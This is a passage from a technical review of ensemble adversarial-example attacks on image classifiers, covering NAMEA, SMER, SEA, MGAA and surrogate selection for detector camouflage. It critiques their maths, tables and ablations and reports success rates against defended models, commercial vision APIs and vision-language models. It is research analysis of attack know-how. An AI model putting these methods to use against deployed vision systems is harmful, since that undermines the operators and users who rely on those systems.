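The mask $m$ is 1 in the attention area and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Inside the area, the mask removes $g_b$, so a colour value with $g_a = 0.5$ and $g_b = -0.8$ rises. Outside the area, $g_a = 0.1$ and $g_b = -0.4$ add up to −0.3, so the colour value falls, although the ordinary gradient alone would have raised it.

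Zou and colleagues call $g_a$ the gradient from the attention area, but it comes from the whole image. It therefore already includes signal from outside the attention area, and $g_b$, which comes only from there, adds to it. They also scale the gradients on $b$ inside the networks, strengthening the middle layers of CNNs and weakening channels with small gradients in ViTs.

NAMEA describes its procedure as meta-learning, with $a$ for training and $b$ for testing. In earlier meta-gradient attacks, the test step starts where training ended, but NAMEA's two paths both start at the current image, and only the mask connects them. The published update also keeps only the last gradient from each path. Both gradients come from the surrogate picked last, so one outer step never adds a CNN's gradient to a ViT's. The other surrogates affect the attack by moving the trial images, and a different one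 may come last in the next outer step.

As in CWA, stepping on the surrogates in turn can still reward agreement. For two surrogates and small, unsigned steps of size $\beta$, the last gradient averaged over both orders is

$$\tfrac12(g_1+g_2)+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2)$$

The agreement term is twice as large, relative to the sum of the gradients, as in the total displacement that CWA uses. This could help NAMEA even without its masks, though the approximation is as rough here as for SVRE and CWA.

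### Results against other ensemble attacks

Zou and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet images, one per category, against nine ViTs and eight CNNs. They limited perturbations to 8/255 and used ten outer steps of 0.8/255. The results are averages over five runs that differed by less than 0.6%. DI-MI-FGSM combines momentum with random resizing of the image.

| Attack | I-FGSM: ViTs / CNNs | MI-FGSM: ViTs / CNNs | DI-MI-FGSM: ViTs / CNNs |
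|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 20.3 / 27.6% | 39.3 / 46.3% | 50.0 / 63.5% |
| SVRE | 18.9 / 32.4% | 37.1 / 51.5% | 55.8 / 70.4% |
| AdaEA | 30.8 / 41.6% | 44.3 / 50.9% | 54.8 / 63.9% |
| CWA | 30.5 / 21.3% | 40.3 / 44.3% | 61.4 / 70.3% |
| SMER | 32.6 / 38.7% | 48.4 / 54.3% | 72.1 / 78.5% |
| NAMEA | 46.7 / 51.0% | 58.7 / 63.2% | 77.5 / 83.7% |

(The paper prints 47.6% for AdaEA with MI-FGSM on CNNs, but its eight individual rates average 50.9%.)

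NAMEA leads in every column. Its advantage over SMER, the attack by Tang and colleagues, is 12 to 14 points with I-FGSM but only about 5 with DI-MI-FGSM. Most of this decline is a ceiling effect, since NAMEA has 19% to 24% fewer failures than SMER in each case. NAMEA needs 32 gradient evaluations per outer step, compared with four for plain averaging, plus the passes for the attention maps.

NAMEA also beat SMER against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, succeeding on 50.3% of images compared with SMER's 39.9%. On the commercial services of Google, Alibaba and Baidu, NAMEA's lead over SMER with DI-MI-FGSM was three to five images out of 100, which is too small to mean much in a sample of that size.

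A CIFAR-10 test in the appendix allows a rough comparison with HEAT, because it uses the same four surrogates, perturbation limit, step size and eight target architectures. With I-FGSM, the averages were 39.6% for AdaEA, 51.5% for CWA, 54.3% for SMER and 76.5% for NAMEA. Ma and colleagues reported 32.3% for AdaEA and 40.3% for HEAT. The models may come from different training runs, which could explain the gap between the two AdaEA figures. HEAT's 8-point lead over AdaEA is still smaller than the leads of CWA (12 points), SMER (15) and NAMEA (37) in the appendix test.

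### Whether non-attention areas explain the gain

Removing the path with masked images lowered NAMEA's average success by 9.2 points, removing the ordinary path lowered it by 7.4, and removing the gradient scaling lowered it by 2. Both paths therefore matter, but the masked-image path might help simply by providing another varied input.

To test this, Zou and colleagues replaced the masks with random block shuffling and rotation, masked everything except the attention area, or used random patches. All of these variants did worse, but they also added the two gradients without a mask in the final update. Zou and colleagues found elsewhere that simply averaging the two gradients does about 2.7 points worse, so part of the difference may come from how the gradients are merged.

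Two other results fit their explanation poorly. Attack success was nearly the same whether the two paths used the same surrogate, different families or a random pairing. If combining the families within one update were essential, using a CNN on one path and a ViT on the other should have helped.

The all-CNN ensemble is a more direct test, because if ViTs use image areas that CNNs do not, attacking the CNNs' non-attention areas should transfer to ViTs even without a ViT surrogate. With this ensemble and I-FGSM, NAMEA fooled ViT targets on only 13.4% of images, 2.1 points more than AdaEA's 11.3%. With the mixed ensemble, its lead over AdaEA on ViTs was 15.9 points. The masks seem to help NAMEA use the ViTs in its ensemble, rather than identify the areas that unseen ViTs use.

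Zou and colleagues report no cosines or variances for the surrogates' gradients, before or after NAMEA's correction. Instead, they measure how much the models' attention areas overlap, and find surprisingly high overlap, even between CNNs and ViTs, after covering ResNet-18's area with noise. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* (2023), the source of the random transformation in their control experiment, proposes that adversarial images transfer better when different models' attention maps agree. The overlap figures don't test this idea because they were measured on noise-covered images, not finished adversarial images. For finished images, Zou and colleagues show only example maps, in which NAMEA moves the targets' attention further from its original position than the other attacks do. This shift could be a result of successful transfer rather than its cause,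 since a classifier that has switched to a wrong label may well attend to a different region.

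## SMER: stepping on one random model at a time

SVRE, AdaEA and HEAT all treat disagreement between surrogates as an obstacle. Tang and colleagues argue instead that each surrogate's gradient contains information that could help against an unseen target, and that making the gradients agree discards some of it. They expect the damage to be greatest when CNN surrogates attack a ViT, or when the ensemble contains both CNNs and ViTs.

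SMER stands for stochastic mini-batch attack with ensemble reweighing. Mini-batch training, the usual way to train a network, updates the parameters after each small batch of examples instead of after the whole data set. SMER treats each surrogate model as its own batch.

### The inner loop without a correction

Like SVRE, SMER takes $M$ inner steps on a trial image before updating the real one. With MI-FGSM as the base attack, one outer step runs as follows.

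1. Copy the current image $x_t$ to a trial image $\tilde x_0$ and set an inner running sum $\tilde G_0$ to zero. Draw a random order of the surrogates in which each comes up once before any comes up again.
2. Take the next surrogate $k$ in that order and multiply its logits by a weight $\omega_k$. Compute the gradient of the resulting loss, normalise it, add it to the running sum and move the trial image:

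$$\hat g_m=\frac{\nabla_x J(\omega_k l_k(\tilde x_m),y)}{\|\nabla_x J(\omega_k l_k(\tilde x_m),y)\|_1},\qquad \tilde G_{m+1}=\tilde\mu\,\tilde G_m+\hat g_m,\qquad \tilde x_{m+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\{\tilde x_m+\beta\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\tilde G_{m+1})\}$$

3. Update the weights of all the surrogates, then return to step 2 until the $M$ inner steps are complete.
4. Discard the trial image and use the normalised sum to move the real one:

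$$G_{t+1}=\mu\,G_t+\frac{\tilde G_M}{\|\tilde G_M\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\{x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(G_{t+1})\}$$

Tang and colleagues use four inner steps per surrogate, so $M=16$ for four surrogates. Both step sizes are 1.6/255 and both decay factors are 1.

SVRE's inner gradient has three terms, $\nabla J_k(\tilde x_m)-\nabla J_k(x_t)+g_t^{ens}$. SMER keeps only the first, so it doesn't compute the ensemble gradient or correct a surrogate's gradient towards it. Each outer step of SMER needs 16 gradient evaluations, plus forward passes for the weights, compared with 36 gradient evaluations for SVRE.

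SMER's random order includes each surrogate exactly four times, which partly makes up for the missing correction. SVRE needs that correction in part because its draws are uneven. Because SMER also normalises every inner gradient and adds the weights, comparing it with SVRE does not isolate the correction's effect.

### How much disagreement survives

Only the first inner step follows one surrogate alone. Every later step follows the sign of the running sum, and by the last step the newest gradient is one of 16. The real image then moves along the sum of all 16, four from each surrogate. SMER therefore averages its surrogates after all, but it does so over gradients from 16 different images. (With I-FGSM, the settings imply that the inner loop has no momentum either. The real image would then follow the last surrogate's gradient alone.)

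As in CWA, normalisation gives every surrogate's gradient equal weight. For example, the gradients $(6,\,4)$ and $(-0.8,\,0.2)$ differ greatly in size. Their plain sum has the signs $(1,1)$, and a small step in that direction raises the first loss and lowers the second. After normalisation the gradients are $(0.6,\,0.4)$ and $(-0.8,\,0.2)$, and their sum has the signs $(-1,1)$. A small step in that direction raises the second loss and lowers the first. The gradients still conflict after normalisation, but the larger one no longer determines the step through its size alone. This could matter a good deal in a mixed ensemble, since HEAT's results suggested that CNN surrogates dominate the average.

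Like CWA's sequential steps, SMER's inner loop may reward agreement between the surrogates' gradients, although the attack is meant to preserve their disagreement. The derivation of this effect fits SMER's random order better than CWA's fixed order.

At each iteration, Tang and colleagues measured what they call discrepancy, the reciprocal of the cosine between the attack's gradient and the ensemble's average gradient at the same image. For example, one of four orthogonal gradients of equal length would have a cosine of 0.5 with their average, and so a discrepancy of 2. SMER's discrepancy fell at first and then rose far above that of SVRE and AdaEA.

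But the discrepancy of SVRE and AdaEA also rose throughout the attack. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of converging within the perturbation limit in so few steps. Whatever the reason, the rise weakens the central argument. If these attacks don't bring their updates closer to the ensemble average, suppressed disagreement is a doubtful explanation for their poor transfer to ViTs. The measure also doesn't show how much the surrogates differ from one another, because it compares the attack's direction with their mean.

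### What the weights can still change

At each inner step SMER computes a reward, the loss of the whole weighted ensemble on the trial image:

$$R=J\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K}\omega_i\,l_i(\tilde x_m),\,y\Big)$$

It then takes a step of gradient descent on $-\ln R$ with a learning rate $\eta=0.02$. Tang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but the reward is a differentiable function of the weights, and ordinary calculus gives the update:

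$$\omega_i\ \leftarrow\ \omega_i+\frac{\eta}{R}\Big(\sum_c q_c\,l_{i,c}-l_{i,y}\Big)$$

Here $q$ holds the weighted ensemble's probabilities and $l_{i,c}$ is surrogate $i$'s logit for label $c$. The bracket is positive when surrogate $i$ gives higher logits to the wrong labels with high ensemble probability than to the true label, and negative when the true label's logit is still higher. SMER thus raises the weights of surrogates that the image already fools, which is the opposite of what min-max weighting does.

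Suppose there are two labels and two surrogates, each with a weight of 0.5. The true label's logit is 4 higher than the other label's in the first surrogate and 4 lower in the second. The ensemble gives both labels equal probability, so $R=\ln 2\approx 0.69$, and one update changes the weights to 0.44 and 0.56.

In an ordinary weighted ensemble, this would shift influence from the first surrogate to the second. In SMER it hardly can, because each inner step uses one surrogate at a time and then normalises its gradient. Write $p$ for the softmax of $\omega_k l_k$, and $A_k$, as before, for the derivatives of the logits with respect to the image. Before normalisation, the gradient is

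$$\omega_k A_k^\top(p-\mathbf 1_y)=\omega_k\,(1-p_y)\,A_k^\top(r-\mathbf 1_y),\qquad r_c=\frac{e^{\omega_k l_{k,c}}}{\sum_{c'\ne y}e^{\omega_k l_{k,c'}}}\ \text{ for } c\neq y,\quad r_y=0$$

Normalisation cancels both factors in front, $\omega_k$ and $1-p_y$, as long as the weight is positive. Only $r$ still depends on the weight. It describes how the attack divides its push among the wrong labels, and $1/\omega_k$ plays the part of a softmax temperature. For three wrong labels with logits of 3, 2 and 0, the division looks like this:

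| Weight | Label with logit 3 | Label with logit 2 | Label with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| 1 | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |

The larger the weight, the more the attack concentrates on the most likely wrong label instead of spreading over several. With only two labels, the weight would have no effect. The reweighting can therefore change how SMER attacks each surrogate, but it cannot give one surrogate more influence than another in the inner sum.

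Negative weights are an exception because they would reverse a surrogate's gradient and strengthen the true label. The pseudocode does not rule them out. While the ensemble is still confident, the update subtracts roughly $\eta$ times a surrogate's lead for the true label over the likely wrong ones. A lead of 10 logits lowers the weight by about 0.2 in one step. The updates start raising the weight once the image fools the surrogate, so the weights may never become negative, but the paper does not report their values.

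### CNN surrogates, mixed surrogates and their targets

The experiments use ImageNet-compatible images, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and ten outer steps. One ensemble has four CNNs (three Inception-type models and a ResNet-101). The other is AdaEA's default mixture of two CNNs and two small ViTs. The table gives average success rates under plain averaging and SMER. The robust ViTs are three transformers built or trained to withstand altered images.

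| Base attack | Four CNNs → adversarially trained CNNs | Four CNNs → robust ViTs | Mixed → ordinary CNNs | Mixed → ordinary ViTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.4 → 49.2% | 28.6 → 41.1% | 61.7 → 79.0% | 55.8 → 75.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 44.0 → 62.1% | 52.9 → 64.6% | 81.8 → 90.8% | 78.5 → 88.4% |
| TIM | 67.1 → 89.4% | 54.2 → 72.8% | 65.9 → 85.3% | 46.1 → 73.6% |
| TI-DIM | 83.1 → 96.4% | 57.9 → 83.3% | 73.0 → 95.3% | 45.7 → 84.6% |

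SMER beats plain averaging in every comparison, and on average it also beats SVRE and AdaEA, though its lead over AdaEA on ViTs was only 0.2 points with I-FGSM and mixed surrogates. In one of the ensembles that Zou and colleagues tested with I-FGSM, AdaEA did slightly better than SMER on ViTs, at 36.9% to 36.2%.

The largest gain in the table, 38.9 points on ordinary ViTs with TI-DIM, is due in large part to a weak baseline. With plain averaging in the mixed ensemble, smoothing the gradient lowers success on ViTs from 78.5% with MI-FGSM to 46.1% with TIM. SMER recovers most of that loss, but its best result on ViTs comes from MI-FGSM, where the gain is 9.9 points. The plain-averaging figures for adversarially trained CNNs match those in the SVRE paper to the decimal, although that paper used a 7 by 7 smoothing filter and Tang and colleagues used a 5 by 5 one. They probably reused the SVRE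 numbers, in which case the gains with TIM and TI-DIM include the effect of a different filter.

If suppressed disagreement limits transfer between families, SMER's lead over AdaEA should be widest where surrogates and targets belong to different families. A second experiment, which used MI-FGSM and three targets from each family, can test this. The table shows five of its seven ensembles.

| Surrogates | CNN targets: AdaEA → SMER | ViT targets: AdaEA → SMER |
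|---|---|---|
| Three CNNs | 76.8 → 87.5% | 38.9 → 44.0% |
| Four CNNs | 78.9 → 91.4% | 42.9 → 51.6% |
| Three ViTs | 58.7 → 70.9% | 80.7 → 93.6% |
| Four ViTs | 61.9 → 80.0% | 88.0 → 98.3% |
| Two CNNs and two ViTs | 74.2 → 85.8% | 71.6 → 83.4% |

SMER does better than AdaEA in every row, but it helps most within a model family, where the gradients should differ least. This is nearly the reverse of the prediction. With four CNNs as surrogates, SMER's failure rate is 59% lower than AdaEA's on CNN targets but only 15% lower on ViTs. With four ViTs, it is 86% lower on ViT targets and 48% lower on CNNs.

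The margin in the last row may also be too large. For the same surrogates, base attack and ViT targets, AdaEA averages 71.6% here but 75.8% in the paper's main results, while SMER's rates are the same in both. With AdaEA's higher average, SMER's lead on ViTs shrinks from 11.8 to 7.6 points.

Changing the ensemble had a much larger effect. Replacing two of the four CNNs with two small ViTs raised SMER's success on ViT targets from 51.6% to 83.4% and lowered its success on CNN targets by 5.6 points. AdaEA, which supposedly wastes diversity, gained almost as much from the same change. Variety among the surrogates therefore helps even an attack that filters out part of their disagreement.

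SMER also improved targeted attacks from CNN surrogates on adversarially trained CNNs. With TI-DIM, its success rate was 27.3%, compared with 5.1% for SVRE and 2.3% for plain averaging. Plain averaging did worst even though it doesn't try to reduce diversity, which counts against Tang and colleagues' conclusion that reducing diversity is incompatible with targeted attacks.

### Random stepping or reweighting

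The paper's ablation starts with plain averaging of logits, then adds the reweighting, then the steps on single surrogates. Success against the three adversarially trained CNNs rose with each addition. The ablation does not include single-surrogate steps without reweighting, so it does not show whether the weights contribute anything to the finished attack.

This gap matters because of the order in which the ablation adds components. When the attack fuses all logits into one loss, the weights determine how strongly each surrogate influences the gradient. When it takes one surrogate at a time and normalises, the weights act only as temperatures, so any gain from reweighting in the first setting may not carry over to the second. The algebra suggests that most of SMER's advantage comes from the inner loop, but the ablation also doesn't separate the effects of that loop's single-surrogate steps,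 look-ahead and normalisation.

*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024) provides some of the missing evidence by testing a simpler strategy, which attacks one surrogate after another without SMER's adaptive weights. The paper compares this sequential strategy with ways of averaging the surrogates. The attacks used MI-FGSM with ten iterations on four CNN surrogates, and the targets were two CNNs and two transformers. The sequential strategy succeeded on 85.2% of images, 2.9 percentage points more than averaging the logits.

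Zhang and colleagues explain this as greedy optimisation, because with few iterations it is more efficient to make progress on one model at a time than on all of them together. The reason may simply be that the sequential strategy updates the image more often. Their description implies that each iteration visits every surrogate, so both strategies would compute 40 gradients, but the sequential one would move the image 40 times and averaging only ten. The sequential strategy would then compute each new gradient on an image already updated with the previous one.

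They also tested gradient alignment as a remedy for conflict. When a surrogate's gradient opposes the mean of the others, alignment removes the opposing part, much as PCGrad does. Adding this to logit averaging gained 1.3 points. Giving each surrogate its own random transformation of the image, which should make the gradients differ more, gained 4.2. The comparison favours diversity, but random transformations usually improve transfer anyway, and the experiment did not test having all surrogates share one transformation.

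Using the models in random order improves the attack further. In SMER, it raised success on the adversarially trained CNNs by about 5% over a fixed sequence. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 1.6 points from shuffling the surrogates in their sequential attack, but the rates they list, 85.2% and 87.8%, differ by 2.6 points. In the ablation of their combined attack, removing the shuffle lowered success by between 0.1 and 1.3 points on five defences.

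One reason order could matter more in SMER is its inner momentum. A gradient stays in the running sum until the end of the loop, so an early one influences more moves than a late one. Over four passes in a fixed order, the first surrogate's gradients contribute to moves 40 times in total, and the last surrogate's contribute 28 times. Shuffling spreads this advantage over all the surrogates.

### Diversity in theory

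Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, give diversity a precise role. Let $f$ be the output of a model drawn at random from all those the attacker might face, $\bar f$ its mean, and $y$ the correct output. For squared loss, the expected loss on an adversarial image splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(f-y)^2\big]=(\bar f-y)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

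They call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity, and a higher total means better transfer. If $y=1$ and two models both output −1, the loss is 4 and comes entirely from vulnerability. Outputs of 0.5 and −2.5 have the same mean but a variance of 2.25, which raises the loss to 6.25. The first of these models still gives the right answer, so more diversity can raise the loss while fooling fewer models. If no output can fall below −1, the strongest possible attack drives every model to −1 and leaves no variance. This diversity is in the models' predictions, not their gradients. According to *TRS*, diverse gradients reduce transfer, since orthogonal gradients between smooth models guarantee that it is low. In experiments with 54 small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Yao and colleagues found that the variance was about a tenth of the loss, so the attack's growing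 success came almost entirely from vulnerability.

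## SEA: changing the set of surrogates between iterations

SMER, the attack by Tang and colleagues, steps on one random surrogate at a time but never leaves its small, fixed ensemble. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, drop the fixed ensemble. Attackers can download dozens of pretrained classifiers, yet most ensemble attacks use fewer than five because each one adds a gradient evaluation to every iteration. The selective ensemble attack (SEA) keeps the number per iteration small and changes which models take part. (These researchers are not the group behind *TRS*.)

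### The draw

SEA needs a pool of $s$ models and the number $m$ of them to use at a time. With MI-FGSM as the base attack, one iteration runs as follows.

1. Draw $m$ different models at random from the pool, each with the same probability.
2. Average their logits at the current image and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Take an ordinary MI-FGSM step with this gradient.
4. Put the models back in the pool, so that the next iteration can draw any of them again.

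Despite the attack's name, nothing in this procedure measures how diverse the drawn models are.

With four models per iteration and ten iterations, SEA needs 40 gradient evaluations per image, the same as plain averaging over a fixed set of four. Using a pool of twenty in full each time would take 200. A given model has a probability of 4/20 of taking part in any one iteration, so it takes part twice on average:

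| Times used in ten iterations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 11% | 27% | 30% | 20% | 12% |

The expected number of different models in the whole attack is

$$s\Big[1-\Big(1-\frac{m}{s}\Big)^T\Big]=20\,(1-0.8^{10})\approx 17.9$$

SEA therefore reaches about 18 of the 20 models for the price of four per iteration.

### Momentum over changing sets

Momentum combines the gradients from these sets of surrogates. Because SEA normalises each gradient and uses a decay factor of 1, every set has equal weight in the running sum. Order still matters because the first set affects all ten updates and the last affects only one.

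Suppose the twenty models have orthogonal gradients of equal length that stay the same throughout the attack. The average over a fixed set of four has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the mean of all twenty, however many iterations the attack runs. SEA's running sum also starts at 0.45, but rises to about 0.75 after five iterations and 0.85 after ten, so its later steps are close to those from averaging all twenty models.

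Real gradients change with the image, so this can only be part of the explanation. SEA may also overfit less, because it fits the image to about 18 models instead of four, and its later draws often include models that have not yet influenced the image.

### Diversity within and across iterations

Yang and colleagues distinguish within-iteration diversity from cross-iteration diversity. Within-iteration diversity depends on $m$, the number of models used in one iteration, which also determines the amount of computation. Cross-iteration diversity depends on $n$, the number of different models used in the whole attack. A fixed ensemble uses the same models in every iteration, so $m = n$, whereas SEA can increase $n$ without more computation.

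The test of this distinction used MI-FGSM against two adversarially trained CNNs and two other defences. Attacks with a fixed set of three surrogates succeeded on 30.8% of images on average. Drawing three surrogates from a pool of four in each iteration raised this to 35.1%. Using all four in every iteration raised it only to 35.2%, so computing a fourth gradient per iteration added almost nothing once the fourth model was in the pool.

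They also measured diversity with cosines, where a lower value means more diversity. They measured cross-iteration diversity by comparing the average gradients of adjacent iterations, and the cosine was 0.0023 with the fixed set of three models and 0.0022 with three drawn from four. They measured within-iteration diversity by comparing the models in one iteration, and the cosine was 0.0062 with three models and 0.0055 with four. Yang and colleagues consider these values consistent with the success rates, but the success rate rose by 4.3 points when the cross-iteration cosine fell by 0.0001 and by 0.1 points when the within-iteration cosine fell by 0.0007.

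The cosine of 0.0023 is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation. It implies that the same three models gave almost unrelated gradients after a single step, so changing the models could hardly make successive gradients less similar. Yet changing them clearly improved the attack. Here, the number of models predicts success better than the cosine does.

### Gains over fixed sets

The main experiments use 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and ten iterations. The pool has twenty CNNs from eight families, including four ResNets, four VGGs and four DenseNets. The targets are two ordinary CNNs, two ViTs, two adversarially trained CNNs and two other defences. The table gives average success rates over the eight targets. Its last column shows how much of the gap in success rate between four and twenty models SEA closes.

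| Base attack | Fixed set of four | SEA, four of twenty | All twenty | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.6% | 88.4% | 93.2% | 77% |
| NI (computes the gradient further along the momentum) | 74.9% | 87.1% | 92.8% | 68% |
| VT (variance tuning) | 85.9% | 91.9% | 96.4% | 57% |
| PGN (seeks flat regions) | 92.9% | 95.9% | 97.6% | 64% |
| DI (random resizing) | 86.5% | 90.6% | 96.8% | 40% |
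| TI (smooths the gradient) | 79.0% | 90.1% | 94.5% | 72% |
| SI (copies at several brightness scales) | 74.9% | 87.4% | 92.7% | 70% |
| SSA (varies the frequency content) | 92.6% | 95.9% | 97.7% | 65% |

SEA's average gain over the fixed set is 8.5 points. Crafting the 1,000 images with MI-FGSM took 5.4 minutes for the fixed set and 5.9 for SEA. SEA also beat SVRE, AdaEA, SMER and CWA when each used a fixed set of four surrogates.

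The largest gains came on ViTs, although the surrogate pool contains only CNNs. With MI-FGSM, success on the two ViTs rose from 53.4% to 78.0%, while using all twenty CNNs together reached 86.5%. An attack on a few CNNs may therefore transfer poorly to ViTs partly because it fits those particular CNNs, not only because the two families differ.

Changing the set of surrogates also helps when they are closely related. Yang and colleagues ran the attack with four surrogates from a single family, drawing three at a time. The gain over a fixed set of three was 4.8 points with ResNets and 3.7 to 4.0 with VGGs, DenseNets or dual-path networks. With one model from each of these four families, the gain was 4.9 points. This suggests that the gain doesn't come mainly from differences between architectures, since mixing families didn't increase it much.

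For targeted attacks with 100 iterations, drawing three of four surrogates raised success on adversarially trained CNNs from 22.1% to 33.1%. Drawing only two gave 30.4% and took a third less time than the fixed set of three. SEA also changed the one-word label from the vision-language model Qwen on 52 of 100 images, compared with 40 for the fixed set. For ChatGLM, the figures were 50 and 39.

SEA can also supply the ensemble for other attacks. With MI-FGSM, drawing three of four surrogates instead of using a fixed set of three improved CWA by 6.0 points, AdaEA by 4.7, SVRE by 4.1 and SMER by 1.8. Under plain averaging, this draw had matched using all four surrogates, but it fell short by 2.7 points under SVRE and 4.9 under SMER. These two attacks already take many inner steps on single surrogates, so leaving one out may weaken them more.

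### What the larger pool costs

Both methods in the comparison use the same number of gradient evaluations, but not the same number of models. SEA has access to twenty, whereas the fixed-set baseline uses only four of them. The gains therefore show that a larger pool helps, which agrees with the results for DRAP, whose lead over CWA came mostly from its 200 surrogates.

The choice of the four models also matters. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues used a fixed set of one ResNet, one VGG, one DenseNet and one dual-path network. On the six targets common to both experiments, this set averaged 71.9% with MI-FGSM, compared with 66.7% for the fixed set in the table above and 85.3% for SEA. A varied set of four would thus have closed a little more than a quarter of the gap to SEA without changing models during the attack.

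One well-chosen model can matter more than several ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues added a fourth model to a pool of three CNNs and let SEA draw from all four. Success on the transformer DeiT-B rose from 58.8% with the three CNNs alone to 63.7% when the added model was ResNet-50, and to 93.8% when it was the transformer CaiT-S instead.

Storage is modest by comparison. The weights of twenty models take about 4.8 GB of graphics memory, compared with about 1 GB for four. Yang and colleagues load the whole pool before the attack. They consider this fair to the baseline because an attacker with a fixed set would also try several sets before choosing one. But after choosing four models, that attacker could delete the other sixteen.

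If the pool does not fit in memory, the attacker must load models during the attack, which takes 3.7 seconds per model on average. Loading four new models in each of the nine later iterations adds about 133 seconds. This delay is acceptable when all 1,000 images go through each iteration together and share the same draw of models. It would be far too long for a single image, since SEA otherwise needs only about a third of a second per image.

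With four models per iteration, attack success rose steeply as the pool grew from four to twenty models and more slowly from twenty to forty. In a ten-iteration attack with a pool of forty, about fourteen models are never used.

### Random draws against a learned rule

SEA's random draw did at least as well as a more elaborate rule that learns each model's probability of taking part and updates it during the attack. In this test, Yang and colleagues drew two models per iteration from the pool of twenty.

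| Selection rule | MI-FGSM | TI |
|---|---|---|
| Random, models can return in later iterations | 83.5% | 86.4% |
| Random, no model returns | 85.5% | 87.6% |
| Learned probabilities | 83.0% | 85.9% |

Ten draws of two models without replacement use each of the twenty models exactly once, while draws with replacement reach only about thirteen of them. The order of the results fits the idea that more distinct models help, but the differences are small. Elsewhere the paper reports 82.4% and 84.3% for what appears to be the same attack with two of twenty models, so a gap of one or two points in this table may mean little.

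### An earlier attack that samples its surrogates

Yang and colleagues describe fixed sets as the common practice. *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack* had already departed from it in 2021. Its method, MGAA, has a pool of ten models and draws six in each iteration. Five serve for training steps, and the sixth stands in for the unseen target:

1. Copy the current image $x_t$ to a trial image.
2. Move the trial image $K$ times along the sign of the gradient from the five models' averaged logits, which gives $\tilde x_K$.
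3. Compute the sixth model's gradient at $\tilde x_K$.
4. Return to the current image and apply only the last move:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\beta\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J_{6}(\tilde x_K,y)\big)$$

With $K=8$, MGAA computes 41 gradients per iteration. It uses 40 of them to choose where to compute the last one, and only that last gradient moves the real image directly. SEA has no such look-ahead and uses every gradient it computes to move the image.

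The ablation uses TI-DIM as the base attack and 40 iterations. Four of the six targets are defended models.

| Version | Gradient evaluations per image | Average success on six targets |
|---|---|---|
| One random model per iteration, no training steps | 40 | 79.5% |
| Average of all ten models, no held-out model | 400 | 92.1% |
| Full attack | 1,640 | 94.6% |

The ablation does not show what random sampling contributes by itself, because no version averages randomly drawn models without the held-out step. The version without training steps is SEA with $m=1$, and the version without a held-out model is plain averaging, which involves no sampling. The full attack averages several randomly drawn models, but it always uses a held-out model as well.

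When reduced to ten iterations, MGAA uses 410 gradient evaluations, close to the 400 that plain averaging uses with 40 iterations. MGAA still scores higher, with 94.0% against 92.1% using TI-DIM and 69.7% against 67.2% using MI-FGSM.

Another test supports SEA's premise more directly, because a changing subset of models did nearly as well as the full pool. With $K=5$ and nine training models plus the held-out one, MGAA uses its entire pool in every iteration and averages 94.5%. With only three training models per iteration, it averages 93.9% for about a third of the computation. However, results on five of the six targets were close to the maximum.

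The paper explains the benefit of the held-out model with much the same alignment argument as for CWA, applied to the training and test gradients. To confirm this, it reports cosines between finished perturbations and the gradients of three targets. They are −0.104, −0.070 and −0.084 for plain averaging, and 0.113, 0.071 and 0.083 for MGAA. The two sets of values are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign, which is suspicious, especially since plain averaging fooled all three targets on more than 96% of images. A different sign convention in the two calculations would explain these numbers better than a reversal of direction.

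### Choosing surrogates with dissimilar gradients

A deliberate choice of surrogates could still be better than a random one if it used the right criterion. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, choose surrogates with low gradient similarity. Their attack optimises a camouflage texture that hides a vehicle from object detectors, which locate and label objects in a picture. They use the same set of surrogates throughout.

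They average the cosine between every pair of candidates' gradients over a sample of images, then build the set greedily. It starts with the least similar pair. At each further step, they find every remaining candidate's highest cosine with the detectors already chosen and add the candidate for which this value is lowest. Take four candidates with invented cosines:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
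| A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| C | | | 0.20 |

The set starts with A and C. B's highest cosine with these two is 0.40 and D's is 0.20, so D is added next. B is very unlike C, but it resembles A, which is already in the set.

Liu and colleagues warn that very similar gradients add little variety and that very different ones conflict. Their rule addresses only similarity, so it would readily select a starting pair whose gradients point in opposite directions. They rely on a later step that realigns the gradients to deal with the conflict.

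Applying the rule gave a set of YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet. In the ablation, attacks using the closely related detectors Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN did far worse than attacks using either of two less similar pairs. Attacks succeeded more often as the set grew from two to four detectors, but adding a fifth, RTMDet, helped little. Liu and colleagues attribute this to RTMDet's gradients overlapping with those of the detectors already in the set.

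The paper does not compare the greedy choice with random selection. Beating two near-duplicates is weak evidence for it, since most random sets of four from a varied pool would also contain several architectures. In another of the paper's results, Swin-T transferred better to CNNs as a single surrogate than YOLOv3 did, which Liu and colleagues attribute to Swin-T's higher gradient similarity to the CNNs in the pool. A rule that seeks the least similar models may therefore pass over broadly representative surrogates like Swin-T in favour of outliers.

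The targets were also the detectors left over from the same pool. To compute the similarities, the researchers needed the gradients of every detector they later treated as unseen. An attacker with that access could attack those detectors directly. A fair test would choose surrogates from one pool, measure success on detectors outside it, and compare the greedy set with many random sets of the same size.

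## Which gains survive equal computation and equal queries

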